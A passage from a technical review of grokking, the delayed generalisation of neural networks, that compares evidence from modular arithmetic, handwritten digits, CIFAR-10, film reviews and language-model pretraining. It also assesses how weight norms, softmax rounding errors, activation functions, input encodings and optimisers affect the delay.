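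The readout adapted to the training set faster than the encoder improved. Chou and colleagues measured this with the last layer's kernel, which gives the similarity between the network's representations of any two examples. They checked how closely the kernel matched the correct answers on training examples and on unseen ones. The match was better on training examples, and the gap was typically largest after the network had fitted the training set but before it began to generalise. The gap shrank as the network generalised.

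The gap was much smaller in comparison runs that did not grok. But five of the six comparisons also used more training data, which would reduce the difference between training and unseen examples anyway, so those five support the account less strongly than if only the delay had changed.

There is also some evidence that the new representations were useful beyond the original task. The researchers froze the encoders that had learned addition and trained probes on them to subtract modulo 113. Late in training, probes on networks that had grokked did better on unseen subtractions than probes on the comparison networks. It is unclear why, especially since the comparison networks had also learned to add.

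### Damage and recovery on digits

In the digit network, by contrast, the representation got worse while test accuracy was on its plateau. Chou and colleagues trained this network on 1,000 images for 200,000 epochs, or a million steps, with starting weights six times the standard size. Before test accuracy eventually rose to about 80%, the accuracy of the linear probe fell and the critical dimension increased. The network's own readout had also overfitted, with a much larger gap between training and unseen images than the probe had.

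The researchers call this "spurious grokking". In their view, an unsuitable training setup degrades the representation and miscalibrates the readout, and the result only resembles the slow learning seen on arithmetic. When they switched to standard starting weights and 10,000 images, a sixth of the full dataset, the delay and the signs of damage disappeared. Because they changed both settings at once, we can't tell which was responsible. Training on so small a share of the images also isn't quite ordinary training for this dataset.

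To show that the recipe severely limits learning, they note that a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, can reach nearly 98% on "the same task". They give no source, experiment or training-set size for this figure. Support vector machines typically reach it when trained on all 60,000 images, and would normally do considerably worse with 1,000. The gap between 80 and 98% is therefore probably due to both the large weights and the small training set. A fair comparison would train both models on the same 1,000 images.

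Whether the digit result is spurious also depends on how grokking is defined. The digit network grokked if the word means a delay between fitting the training set and doing well on unseen examples, though its final accuracy was modest, but not if it means slowly building a representation that the network lacked at the start.

Fan and colleagues also used linear probes on digits, and in their 12-layer networks, probe accuracy rose in every layer at the same time as test accuracy. This suggests that late generalisation on digits does involve better representations. The result is compatible with the earlier finding if the representation deteriorates while the network fits and overfits its training images, then recovers during the late rise in test accuracy.

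The important difference from arithmetic is then that images reach a network in a usable form, as the second view holds, while arithmetic symbols do not. Bad training can therefore spoil a useful starting point on digits but not on arithmetic. This makes a delay on digits weak evidence about how networks discover a rule from scratch.

### Do deep networks always grok?

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, claim that grokking is widespread in practical training and does not require enlarged starting weights. Their evidence from networks with ordinary starting weights concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. A network is robust if it still answers them correctly.

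After each training step, the researchers attacked the network's test images and measured its accuracy on the altered versions. The attack adjusted the pixels in several small steps, usually ten, each chosen to increase the network's error, and could change no pixel by more than a fixed amount. Their main example was ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes.

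Accuracy on the altered photographs started to rise after about 10,000 steps, and by about 200,000 steps it almost equaled accuracy on the unaltered test photographs. Humayun and colleagues call this delayed robustness. They report similar late rises on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and on Imagenette, a ten-class selection from ImageNet. They used standard starting weights and no weight decay in all these experiments. They also saw robustness rise late on 1,000 handwritten digits, with standard starting weights and mild weight decay.

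This is a real delay on realistic images, but it isn't grokking in the sense used here. The networks learned to classify ordinary unseen photographs well before they became robust to changes designed to cause mistakes, which is a different ability. The test images also changed after every update because the attacks targeted the current network, whereas a normal test set stays fixed.

Humayun and colleagues argue that one internal process causes both kinds of delay. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions, and inside each region its output is a linear function of the input. The researchers estimated how many region boundaries lie close to an image by placing a small set of points around it and counting the units that were on for some of these points and off for others.

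In most runs, this count fell, rose until the network had fitted the training set, then fell again. During the second fall, boundaries moved away from the images and gathered where the network switches from one class to another, and the network's output changed more smoothly around each image. This fall came before the late rise in robustness, and before delayed generalisation in networks trained on digits from enlarged starting weights. It also accompanied grokking in a transformer trained on modular addition. The shared pattern suggests a connection, but the researchers say they don't know why the boundaries move so late.

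Adding correctly labelled training images made the networks robust sooner, just as more data shortens the delay in grokking. But weight decay had no consistent effect on when the boundary moved, whereas stronger weight decay usually shortens the delay on arithmetic. Deeper networks trained on digits became robust sooner, while Fan and colleagues' deeper networks generalised later. This last contrast is less informative because Fan and colleagues used enlarged starting weights.

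Even delayed robustness does not always appear. Humayun and colleagues removed batch normalisation from their main image networks. It rescales the signals inside a network using averages over each batch of examples, and is a standard part of ResNet-18. When they put it back, robustness to the attacks on CIFAR-10 either did not rise late or took much longer to do so. When they trained a ResNet-18 with batch normalisation on the full ImageNet dataset, the number of nearby boundaries kept rising, with no sign of the final fall.

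### Evidence from CIFAR-10 since 2024

Later papers sometimes cite delayed robustness as if it were ordinary grokking on images. For example, Singh and colleagues (2025) cite Humayun and colleagues when they write that researchers have observed grokking in image networks trained on CIFAR-10. The experiments by Singh and colleagues, in which one network teaches another, cover only modular arithmetic, so their paper adds no new evidence of late generalisation on photographs.

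Chou and colleagues made a more relevant observation in 2026, although they were studying something else. They trained ResNet-18 on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs for 4,000 epochs, or about 1.6 million steps, without weight decay but with the usual random cropping and flipping. With correct labels, accuracy on unseen photographs kept rising after the network had fitted the training set, but they reported no separate late stage of learning.

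With 10 or 20% of the labels replaced by wrong ones, accuracy on unseen photographs rose, fell and then partly recovered. Only the recovery resembles grokking, because the network had already done well on unseen photographs near the start, before the wrong labels interfered. The pattern disappeared when the wrong labels were removed.

One long run with correct labels shows that training a standard image network for a long time isn't enough to produce grokking on CIFAR-10, though it might occur under other settings. Jeffares and van der Schaar likewise concluded in 2025 that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had failed.

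### In what sense is the effect weaker?

The delay can be as long on realistic datasets as on some algorithmic ones. The review network began to improve on unseen examples after about ten times as many steps as it needed to fit its training set. In the running example of addition modulo 113, the ratio was about seven. The length of the delay depends as much on the training settings as on the data. Power and colleagues' division network had a ratio above 100, but they had chosen settings that would show how late generalisation can come. On digits, Liu and colleagues could lengthen the delay by weakening weight decay, at least over part of the range they tested.

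The sharpness of the jump in accuracy gives a clearer but still rough ordering. The jump is most dramatic on arithmetic, still distinct on digits and much more gradual on reviews. The molecule network's loss also fell suddenly, but that fall can't be ranked directly against a sudden rise in accuracy.

Starting accuracy limits how much accuracy can jump later. Guessing gives less than 1% on addition modulo 113, 10% on digits and about 50% on reviews, so a late rise on reviews could add only about 50 percentage points. On realistic data, models can also do better than guessing during the plateau, as in the digit run that paused at 30 to 40%.

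A theorem in *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint* (Tan and Huang, 2023) suggests why. Under certain assumptions, a network that fits its training set will also be right on any test example within some distance of a training example. This distance can grow as the weights shrink, and test accuracy is at least the share of test examples within it. This helps only if nearby examples have the same answer. Similar images of digits usually do, so a network can get many unseen digits right by treating them like familiar ones. The same strategy fails on sums because similar sums have different answers.

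The arithmetic networks also end with higher accuracy, close to 100% after long training. The delayed digit runs end at about 75 to 80%, well below what ordinary training on the full set achieves. Some of this shortfall comes from having less data, but it shows that long training doesn't fully make up for the altered recipe.

The most consistent difference is the size of the starting weights. Arithmetic networks grok from standard weights, while the digit, review and molecule networks needed weights 3 to 100 times larger. The small training sets are less of a difference, because networks learning addition also show a delay only when much of the addition table is left out of training.

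Routine training techniques may also hide delayed generalisation on images. Tan and Huang found that adding random noise to the inputs during training made networks generalise sooner on both digits and modular addition. They suggest that data augmentation, the common practice of altering training images by cropping or flipping them, has a similar effect and may explain why grokking is rare in ordinary training. Golechha's result with dropout also suggests that routine techniques can hide the delay.

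But these techniques can't be the whole explanation, because the difference between the datasets remains even when the training recipe is simple. Liu and colleagues' plain three-layer network had no delay on digits once its starting weights had the standard scale, whereas a plain transformer with standard starting weights does grok addition.

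## Whether language models grok

Language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large collection of text. They are a natural test of the second view, under which a delay should occur wherever a network has to learn good representations from scratch. A network receives words as arbitrary symbols, much as it receives numbers in modular addition, so nothing in the symbols for "cat" and "dog" shows that both are animals.

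In 2022, Liu and colleagues conjectured that grokking might occur in language tasks. They had not seen clear signs of it in large language models and offered two possible reasons. First, language has a complicated structure, so its best representation may be much messier than the line or circle that suits arithmetic. Second, pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, gives a model useful representations before it is applied to any particular task.

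Pretraining could explain why a pretrained model doesn't grok when trained further on a small task, but not any absence of grokking during pretraining itself, which starts from random weights. Liu and colleagues' film-review network also started without pretrained word representations, yet it showed only a weak delay in generalization, and only when its starting weights were enlarged.

### Why ordinary pretraining leaves little to measure

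In ordinary pretraining, a model is trained on most passages only once or a few times. Its loss on a passage it hasn't been trained on before is in effect a test loss. The model has no long period in which it fits the training text but fails on new text. The same was true of the five-digit addition network that trained on fresh sums. Neel Nanda, who ran that experiment, concluded that grokking is probably not relevant to large language models, because they are rarely trained on the same data twice.

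That could change if developers run out of high-quality human text. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that training much longer on the same data could then produce late generalisation. This extrapolates from small tasks such as modular addition. Repeating text can also badly damage a large model's performance, and the amount of data that favours a general rule over memorising probably differs between skills.

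### Could many small jumps add up to a smooth curve?

A model learns many skills at different times, which could hide a sudden change in any one of them. Nanda and Tom Lieberum suggested that the smooth loss curve of a large model is the sum of many small transitions, each caused by one circuit forming. The five-digit addition network learned one digit at a time, and a network adding 15-digit numbers showed 16 separate drops in loss. If a model learned thousands of skills like this, its total loss would look smooth. They offered the idea as speculation, but it gets some support from the two-part circuit that continues repeated passages, which forms within a narrow stretch of training in language models with up to 13 billion weights.

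The hypothesis would lose support if individual skills, measured often and on a continuous scale, improved as smoothly as the total. It is hard to refute because its defenders can always reply that a smoothly improving skill is made up of smaller ones. A fair test would have to specify the skills in advance, ideally by identifying the circuit behind each one.

Whether a change looks abrupt also depends on the measure. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a model with 3.6 million weights to write Shakespeare one character at a time. They report abrupt changes in the length and correctness of its words that did not appear in the loss curve. But a word is correct only if every letter is, so gradual improvement on letters can look abrupt when measured on words. If the chance of getting each letter right rises from 70% to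 90%, and the letters are independent, the chance of getting a five-letter word right rises from 17% to 59%. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had raised this objection against claims of sudden abilities in large models. Hong and Hong discuss it and argue that agreement between several measures answers it.

Even if the hypothesis is right, it doesn't follow that language models grok, because these sudden improvements could happen on training text and unseen text at the same time.

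### Searching for a delay in natural text

Three studies have looked for a delay during pretraining on natural text, but none found one that meets the definition used here.

In *Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (2024), Lv, Xie and colleagues trained a model with 162 million weights on 40 billion tokens. At intervals, they showed it 50 sequences of random tokens, about 900 tokens in all, followed by the start of one of those sequences, and tested whether it copied the rest. Training loss levelled off after about 5 billion tokens, but copying accuracy stayed low until 10 billion and surged at 15 billion. When the researchers halved or doubled the text in each training step, the model still needed about 38,000 steps to learn to copy.

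The researchers trained the model on one task and tested it on another. A flat overall loss doesn't show that the model had fitted whatever copying its training text required. Lv and colleagues reply that a separate measure of how well the model used earlier context had stopped improving after about 4,000 steps. But ordinary text rarely demands exact recall from hundreds of random tokens. The surge may therefore show the model learning a harder version of a skill later, rather than a gap between seen and unseen examples of the same task.

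Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined a much larger model, OLMoE, at ten points in its pretraining. OLMoE has 7 billion weights and was trained on its text roughly once. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. Li and colleagues found no single delay across the whole dataset, so they looked for delays within parts of it.

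They counted a training passage as memorised once its loss had fallen below a threshold and stayed close to its final value. They grouped passages by when this happened, and grouped test questions by when the model began to answer them correctly and consistently. Then they paired each group of passages with a group of questions on similar content. In the four mathematics pairs they show, accuracy on the questions rose after loss on the passages had levelled off. The delay was longer for passages the model memorised later.

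Calling these passages "memorised" overstates how well the model predicts them. On scientific text, Li and colleagues tested loss thresholds between 1.5 and 2.0, at which the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14 to 22%. They also acknowledge that the loss on a passage can settle before the model has trained on it. In that case, a low loss is a form of generalisation.

The way the test questions are grouped also creates part of the result. If researchers select questions because the model started getting them right at a certain step, accuracy on those questions will jump at about that step. Li and colleagues also gave each version of the model extra training to follow instructions before testing it. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* that this makes it unclear how much of the delay comes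 from pretraining.

Li and colleagues' findings about the experts are more persuasive, because they don't depend on the test questions. After the loss on a group of passages had settled, the routes those passages took through the experts became more alike, especially in the early layers. Routes for mathematics and routes for code did not steadily converge with each other. The model was apparently still reorganising how it processed text it already predicted fairly well, much as the addition network did during its plateau. The similarity of the routes also correlated with benchmark accuracy, at about 0.93 to 0.98. But these correlations come from at most ten points in training, and any two quantities that change steadily over the same period will tend to correlate.

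Muckatira and colleagues came closer to the usual comparison between training and test examples. They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million weights on web text for 2,000 steps, then tested them on pairs of sentences such as "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert". A model was right if it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. They called a pair exposed if the phrase that determines which sentence is grammatical appeared word for word in the training text, in either its grammatical or ungrammatical form.

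On five grammatical patterns, the 60-million-weight models usually reached 80% accuracy on exposed pairs 100 to 900 steps before they reached it on unexposed pairs. Random divisions of the pairs into groups of the same sizes rarely gave such long lags. But the models had not fitted their training text when the lag appeared, since their training loss was still falling, from 7.59 at step 100 to 4.00 at step 2,000.

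Exposed phrases probably also contain more common words, which a model would learn sooner whether or not it had seen the exact phrase. The lag could therefore come from the difference between common and rare words. The random divisions control for the size of the groups but not for how common their words are. A phrase also counted as exposed if it first appeared near the end of the 2,000 steps, when the model might already have learned to judge it.

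The same experiment gives mixed evidence on whether smooth curves hide small transitions. The models improved on different grammatical patterns at different times while the total loss fell smoothly, as Nanda and Lieberum would expect. However, the models' preference for the grammatical sentence, measured as a difference in log-probability, rose gradually. On one kind of subject–verb agreement, it was −0.26 at step 200 and then 0.21, 0.60, 1.16 and 1.89 at steps 300, 400, 500 and 600. These figures are averages over many nouns and verbs, so they could hide sudden changes on individual words.

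### Grokking on two-step facts

Researchers have found clear grokking in the kind of network used for language models when they train it repeatedly on facts generated by a rule. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), Wang, Yue and colleagues invented 2,000 entities and linked them at random through 200 kinds of relation, which gave 40,000 basic facts. They trained the network on these and on two-step facts that combine two of them. For example, if Barack's wife is Michelle and Michelle was born in 1964, then Barack's wife was born in 1964. Every entity and relation was a single symbol, so the data contained no natural language.

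In the main run, the training set contained 7.2 two-step facts for each basic fact that could be used to build them. The network fitted this set in about 14,000 steps, and until then its accuracy on unseen two-step facts never exceeded 9.2%. That accuracy approached 100% only after about 50 times as many steps. At 512 examples per step, the network needed about 23 passes through the data to fit the training set and more than 1,000 to generalise, which meets the definition of grokking.

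The network correctly inferred an unseen two-step fact only when the basic facts behind it had already appeared in other two-step facts. Otherwise it failed, even after 2 million training steps. Wang and colleagues swapped internal signals between inputs and found that the lower layers look up the first fact and the upper layers look up the second. The upper layers therefore need their own copy of any fact used in the second step, but nothing in training pushes the network to copy facts that it never uses there.

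When the network finished memorising, its middle layers already represented the intermediate entity, Michelle in the example, but its answer barely depended on that information. This dependence grew during the delay, which fits the first view, according to which one part of a rule helps little until the other parts work.

The length of the delay depended on the ratio of two-step facts to basic ones. At a ratio of 18, the network reached 96.7% accuracy on unseen facts before it had finished fitting the training set, so the delay nearly disappeared. When the ratio was fixed, the delay lasted about the same number of passes through the data on a larger dataset. Wang and colleagues conclude that the mix of data matters more than the amount, and they present this as a correction to the idea of a critical dataset size.

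The two ideas can be reconciled by comparing how much each solution has to store. Unlike the rule for modular addition, the generalising solution here also has to store the basic facts, so the amount it stores grows with the dataset. In the main run, a network that memorised everything would have to store about 314,000 facts, while the two-step method needs at most two copies of the 40,000 basic ones. Enlarging the dataset at a fixed ratio increases both amounts but does not change their relative size.

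Wang and colleagues also trained a network to compare two entities, for instance by age. It grokked this task too, and it could compare entities that had appeared in training only in basic facts. The network looks up both facts at the same time in the same layers, so it doesn't need a second copy of them.

Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025), in *Grokking in the Wild*, tried to produce the same effect with facts from Wikipedia. Real facts are sparse, and their source had only about one multi-step question for every two basic facts. A network trained on the original comparison questions reached 100% training accuracy but showed no late improvement on new combinations of facts.

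The researchers then used a language model to generate more facts, some of them false, and more questions. The comparison task, which asks whether two places are in the same country, grew from 120 basic facts and 60 questions to 1,000 facts and 8,000 questions. When the facts were short statements, the network kept improving on new combinations after it had fitted the training set, reaching 96% accuracy, compared with 59% without the generated data. When it had to chain facts together, it reached only 7% on new combinations, with no late jump. Wang and colleagues' experiments showed the same difference between comparing and chaining. When the facts came in full paragraphs, the gains on comparison were modest.

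The 96% result meets the definition of grokking, but the network grokked only after Abramov and colleagues' additions had made the data less realistic. By then, more than 99% of the comparison questions and 88% of the basic facts were generated, and the answers followed an exact rule. Abramov and colleagues take the result as proof that grokking is not confined to contrived datasets, but theirs was in effect an algorithmic dataset about real places.

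### Where the line runs

For language, dividing data into algorithmic and realistic is less useful than dividing it by whether examples repeat and whether a hidden rule links them. In all the clear cases of grokking, a network trains many times on a limited set of examples linked by an exact rule that it can't detect at first. The network trained on fresh five-digit sums had a rule to learn but no repetition, and it did not grok. Repetition isn't enough by itself either. The original Wikipedia questions contained too few examples of the rule, while the invented facts, at a ratio of 18, contained so many that the network learned the rule almost at once.

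This also counts against a simple version of Liu and colleagues' conjecture. A language model learns its representations from scratch during pretraining, and generalising depends heavily on them, yet that alone has not produced a clear delay in generalisation. Without repeated examples, the model has little opportunity to fit its training set before it generalises.

Delayed generalisation can also occur on tasks where partial solutions are useful. For example, enlarging a network's starting weights can delay generalisation on handwritten digits, where simple features already work well. In practice, though, dividing tasks by whether they have useful partial solutions comes close to dividing them into algorithmic and realistic ones, because exact rules without useful partial versions are more common in generated data.

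Natural language contains some exact rules, however, and a model trained on a small body of text for hundreds of passes might grok a few of them. The pretraining studies trained models on their text about once, and the studies with heavy repetition used short lists of mostly generated facts. To settle the question, researchers would need to train a model on the same natural text many times and measure its accuracy on each rule separately, both on sentences it had fitted and on sentences outside the training data.

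## What happens when the data or the recipe is changed

Experiments that change one thing at a time can help separate the three explanations. If the training recipe matters most, changing it should create or remove the delay on any dataset, whereas if the data matter most, changing the data under a fixed recipe should create or remove it.

Changing the data or the training recipe can shorten the delay by speeding up generalisation or slowing down memorisation. Many studies measure the timing of only one, which makes their results harder to interpret.

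### Limiting the size of the weights

Liu and colleagues nearly eliminated the delay in the running example by holding the weight norm constant at 0.8 times the standard starting norm. The norm usually grows while the network memorises, so holding it constant may work partly by making memorisation harder.

In June 2026, Truong investigated why the norm matters by holding it fixed and dividing the network's output scores by an adjustable number, the temperature. Changing only the temperature reproduced the full range of delays that different norms had produced. Returning the scores to their usual size removed about 85% of the norm's effect. A large norm therefore seems to delay generalisation mainly by making the scores large. This applies to the usual logarithmic loss; with squared error, the targets fix the size of the scores and the norm acts in some other way.

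Singh, Misra and Orvieto had found the opposite, that shrinking a transformer's outputs slowed grokking. But they let the weight norm change freely, so the network could have restored the size of its outputs by enlarging its weights.

Both norm experiments favour the recipe explanation, because the delay changed while the data stayed the same. Neither included images, so they don't explain why images need larger starting weights before a delay appears.

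### Rounding errors and weight decay

Large scores can also stop a network from generalising at all. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, trace this to rounding errors in the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. If the right answer has score z, the softmax gives it the probability

e^z / (sum of e^score over all answers)

Computers usually store these numbers to about seven significant digits. If the right answer's score is 17 points above every other score, each wrong answer's term is only e^(−17), or about 0.00000004, times the right answer's term, and the computer can round the total to the right answer's term alone. The probability becomes exactly 1 and the loss exactly 0, so training stops pushing the right answer's score up. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. When they deliberately removed this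 push, generalisation stopped in much the same way.

Scores grow this large because a network that has memorised its training set can still lower its loss by becoming more confident. Prieto and colleagues found that the updates then mostly multiplied all the scores by the same factor, which raises confidence without changing any answers. Generalisation therefore slows down, and it may stop altogether once the softmax collapses.

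They tested this on addition modulo 113, using a network with two hidden layers and no weight decay. When they computed the softmax with more digits, the collapse came later and test accuracy rose further, while fewer digits made it come sooner. Smaller training sets also brought the collapse forward, and with 40% of the addition table it came before test accuracy improved at all. This may explain why Power and colleagues' division network, trained on half of its table, generalised without weight decay, while Nanda and colleagues' network, trained on 30%, needed it.

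More digits only postpone the problem, so Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential in the softmax. Their version, StableMax, uses z + 1 when the score z is zero or more and 1/(1 − z) when it is negative. A score of 20 outweighs a score of 0 by about 485 million to 1 under the softmax, but by only 21 to 1 under StableMax. Trained on the same 40% of the table, still without weight decay, the network now grokked, and its weight norm rose substantially as it did.

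With a second change, OrthoGrad, the network generalised quickly without overfitting first. OrthoGrad deletes the part of each update that would only scale up the scores, usually the part that points along the current weights. The StableMax and OrthoGrad results are strong evidence that, on arithmetic, the recipe can determine both whether a network generalises and how long it takes.

Rounding errors also complicate comparisons between runs with and without weight decay. Long runs without it often show sudden spikes in training loss, which some researchers had linked to grokking. Liu, Cao and colleagues, in *Grokking or Glitching?*, attribute these spikes to rounding errors in the loss calculation. So removing weight decay can expose a network to numerical faults as well as removing the pressure towards smaller weights.

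*Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) reports that the Muon optimiser sped up grokking on modular addition, but that all nine configurations tested at modulus 113 later stopped generalising. With AdamW, the more common optimiser, accuracy also fell below the paper's threshold in four of five runs.

### Learned activation functions

Each unit in a network passes its input through an activation function, most often ReLU. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched for a better function for each task. They trained a network from random weights, adjusted the shape of the function to improve accuracy on held-out examples, and repeated the process with new random weights. The resulting function could replace ReLU in later training runs.

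On addition modulo 27, networks with one hidden layer learned about ten times faster with the new activation function than with ReLU, which nearly eliminated the delay. The functions found for modular addition looked like sine waves, which are a building block of the Fourier solution, so the search had already found part of what a ReLU network has to learn during training. The result supports both the explanation based on representations and the one based on the recipe. Some networks with the new function lost test accuracy when training continued, whereas ReLU networks that grokked kept theirs.

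The same search gave little benefit on four collections of images, including handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. When the search started from ReLU, it ended close to GELU, a smooth variant already in wide use. Teney and colleagues conclude that grokking comes from a mismatch between the data and the network's design. They think researchers arrived at ReLU largely by improving performance on images, which supports Pope's suggestion that standard recipes suit images because researchers tuned them on images. But the image experiments compared final accuracy, not learning speed, so they don't show whether learned activation functions would shorten an induced delay on images.

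Teney and colleagues also kept the images but had the network output the class as a single number, such as 7 for a handwritten 7, instead of choosing among ten classes. ReLU networks did worse on this version, and learned activation functions clearly helped. How well a network suits a dataset therefore depends on the form of the answers as well as on the inputs.

### Changing how the numbers are encoded

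Prieto and colleagues removed the delay in generalization on modular addition by changing only the form of the inputs. Their network normally received each number as 113 inputs, with a 1 in the position for that number and 0 everywhere else. They instead gave each number its own random 14-digit code of zeros and ones. Training and test accuracy then rose together without weight decay.

The random codes contained no information about the order of the numbers, so they were not a better representation in Liu, Michaud and Tegmark's sense. Prieto and colleagues think the codes removed the delay by making the examples harder to memorise. The result favours the memorisation explanation and shows that an arithmetic rule does not produce a delay by itself.

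However, the change also affected the network in two ways, either of which could have contributed to the result. With two numbers per sum, the inputs fell from 226 to 28, which cut the weights in a first layer of 200 units from 45,200 to 5,600. Different numbers shared inputs under the new codes, so an update on one sum affected more of the others.

Adding irrelevant inputs lengthens the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui added up to 40 random bits to each example in six arithmetic tasks modulo 7, keeping the rules, hidden layer size and training settings the same. The delay between 95% training accuracy and 95% test accuracy grew roughly exponentially with the number of random bits, with a correlation of 0.92 between the number of bits and the logarithm of the delay.

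Random bits help a network memorise by giving it more ways to tell training examples apart, but the network has to learn to ignore them to do well on unseen examples. Miller and colleagues found a weaker effect when the network started from smaller weights, so the data and the recipe interact.

This result doesn't transfer directly to images. Photographs contain a lot of irrelevant detail that a network could use to memorise them, yet ordinary image training shows no comparable delay. This may be because irrelevant inputs matter less when the useful ones are easy to find.

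### More data and 384 combinations of settings

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, compared the effect of adding training data with the effects of changing network width, learning rate and weight decay. Kataria trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. On each task, the experiment tested every combination of three widths, four training fractions, four learning rates and four strengths of weight decay, giving 384 configurations in all. Training failed in 28 of them. Of the other 356, 297 reached 95% test accuracy within 150,000 steps.

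For those 297 runs, Kataria fitted the formula

time to 95% test accuracy ∝ width^(−0.27) × data^(−2.04) × (learning rate)^(−0.50) × (weight decay)^(−0.64)

where data means the share of the table used for training. The formula accounts for about 73% of the variation in the logarithm of the time. The last two columns below show how much faster it predicts that a network will generalise.

| Setting | Range tested | Speed-up from doubling it | Speed-up over the whole range |
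|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the table | 30% to 97% | 4.1 times | 11 times |
| Weight decay | 0.1 to 3 | 1.6 times | 9 times |
| Learning rate | 0.001 to 0.03 | 1.4 times | 5.5 times |
| Width | 128 to 512 | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |

Across the ranges in this experiment, the learning rate and weight decay together change the predicted time by a factor of about 48, compared with 11 for the amount of data. The amount of data has by far the largest exponent, as Kataria emphasises, but a researcher who already uses half of the table can double the training set only once, while the learning rate and weight decay can each vary by a factor of 30 or more. The exponents therefore don't show that the data matter more than the recipe.

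The experiment also measured the total time to generalise instead of the delay after memorising, and it included runs with hardly any delay. This may partly explain why the exponent for weight decay is −0.64 and not the −1 that Liu, Michaud and Tegmark's formula predicts. The total includes the time spent fitting the training set, and weight decay affects that time much less. Weight decay also made less difference when the network had more data.

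Fewer than 60% of the runs generalised at a weight decay of 0.1, while nearly all did at 1 or above. Kataria suggests that weight decay below about 1 suppresses generalisation no matter how long training lasts. But the runs ended after 150,000 steps, and Varma and colleagues had seen networks generalise after millions, so some of the failed runs may only have needed more training.

All of this concerns the amount of arithmetic data. It offers no direct evidence about why arithmetic differs from images.

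### Flat solutions on arithmetic, photographs and text

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a network towards flat solutions, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. At each step, it moves the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the training loss fastest, calculates the gradient there and uses that gradient to update the original weights. In *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, Harwani (2026) tested SAM on both arithmetic and realistic data.

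The arithmetic experiments trained small transformers on 30% of the pairs for addition modulo 97 and 113. Without weight decay, SAM found very flat solutions, but none of the 180 runs generalised. With weight decay, SAM reduced the epochs needed by a factor of up to four in one-layer transformers and up to two in two-layer ones. Each SAM step requires two gradient calculations instead of one, so computation falls by only about half those factors.

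Harwani also built a small network by hand to show why flatness might not be enough. One version memorised the training examples, using a separate unit for each, and the other generalised, using units that many examples shared. The two versions were exactly as flat as each other by one standard measure, but the memorising version's weight norm grew with the number of examples while the generalising version's stayed the same. This agrees with Varma and colleagues' account of efficiency.

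Harwani then combined SAM with weight decay on CIFAR-10 and on SST-5, a set of film-review sentences labelled with five grades of sentiment. The networks again reached the accuracy targets in fewer epochs. For both datasets, the target was 99% accuracy on the training data. On unseen data, it was 75% for CIFAR-10 and 45% for SST-5.

These results aren't evidence of grokking on photographs or text. The recorded time is when a run had met both conditions, so it could be the time taken to fit the training set. An image network can reach 75% accuracy on unseen photographs before it reaches 99% on its training photographs, and then there is no delay for SAM to shorten. Showing an effect on grokking would require reporting when each run met each condition.

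Harwani also added SAM to Liu, Michaud and Tegmark's digit and review experiments, in which enlarged starting weights delay generalisation. SAM again helped the networks reach their accuracy targets sooner, but these were only 60% for digits and 54% for reviews, the latter barely above guessing. The results support the general claim that SAM can speed up learning, but they don't show that delayed generalisation has the same cause in arithmetic and realistic data.

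### OrthoGrad on handwritten digits

Cueto-Mendoza and Kelleher (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks Training Efficiency*, report switching on OrthoGrad at a random point between epochs 5,000 and 20,000 while training on modular addition and on handwritten digits. On average over three runs, test accuracy jumped 39 to 44 epochs later on addition and 59 to 77 epochs later on digits. In shorter experiments, switching it on within the first 150 epochs produced no jump.

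This may mean that one change can trigger late generalisation on both kinds of data, but it is unclear which method Cueto-Mendoza and Kelleher tested. They describe OrthoGrad as adding large constants to the loss, whereas Prieto and colleagues' method removes part of the gradient. Adding a constant to the loss doesn't change the gradient unless it causes rounding errors.

The digit network also performed unusually badly from the start. Its accuracy was only about 30 to 50% between epochs 50 and 150, despite training on all 60,000 images. Networks of this kind normally classify well over 90% of the digits correctly after a few epochs. The late jump could be a recovery from a fault in training, so it is weak evidence on whether normal digit training contains a hidden delay.

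### Grokked and steadily trained networks

In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that groks ends up with a different solution from one that learns steadily. They switched between grokking and steady learning by changing only the size of the starting weights. One task was addition modulo 113. The other was to classify a 16 × 16 grid of magnetic spins as ordered or disordered, which resembles recognising a small black-and-white image.

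A run counted as grokking if the delay was longer than the time the network took to fit its training set. Grokking began when the starting weights were about three times the standard size on the magnetic patterns, but only about 0.4 times on addition. At the standard size, the addition network therefore grokked while the pattern network learned steadily.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring how much the recipe must change for each kind of data. It suggests that the recipe controls the delay on both tasks, while the data help determine which settings produce it. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because the tasks also used different networks and training sets. The pattern network detected local features and trained on 300 examples, while the addition network had a single hidden layer and trained on 70% of the addition table, or about 8,900 examples.

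Within each task, the network learned the same features by both routes, so the delay didn't improve what it learned. On addition, the units responded to waves, as in the Fourier solution. On the patterns, their responses followed the energy of the grid, which depends on how many neighbouring spins have opposite values.

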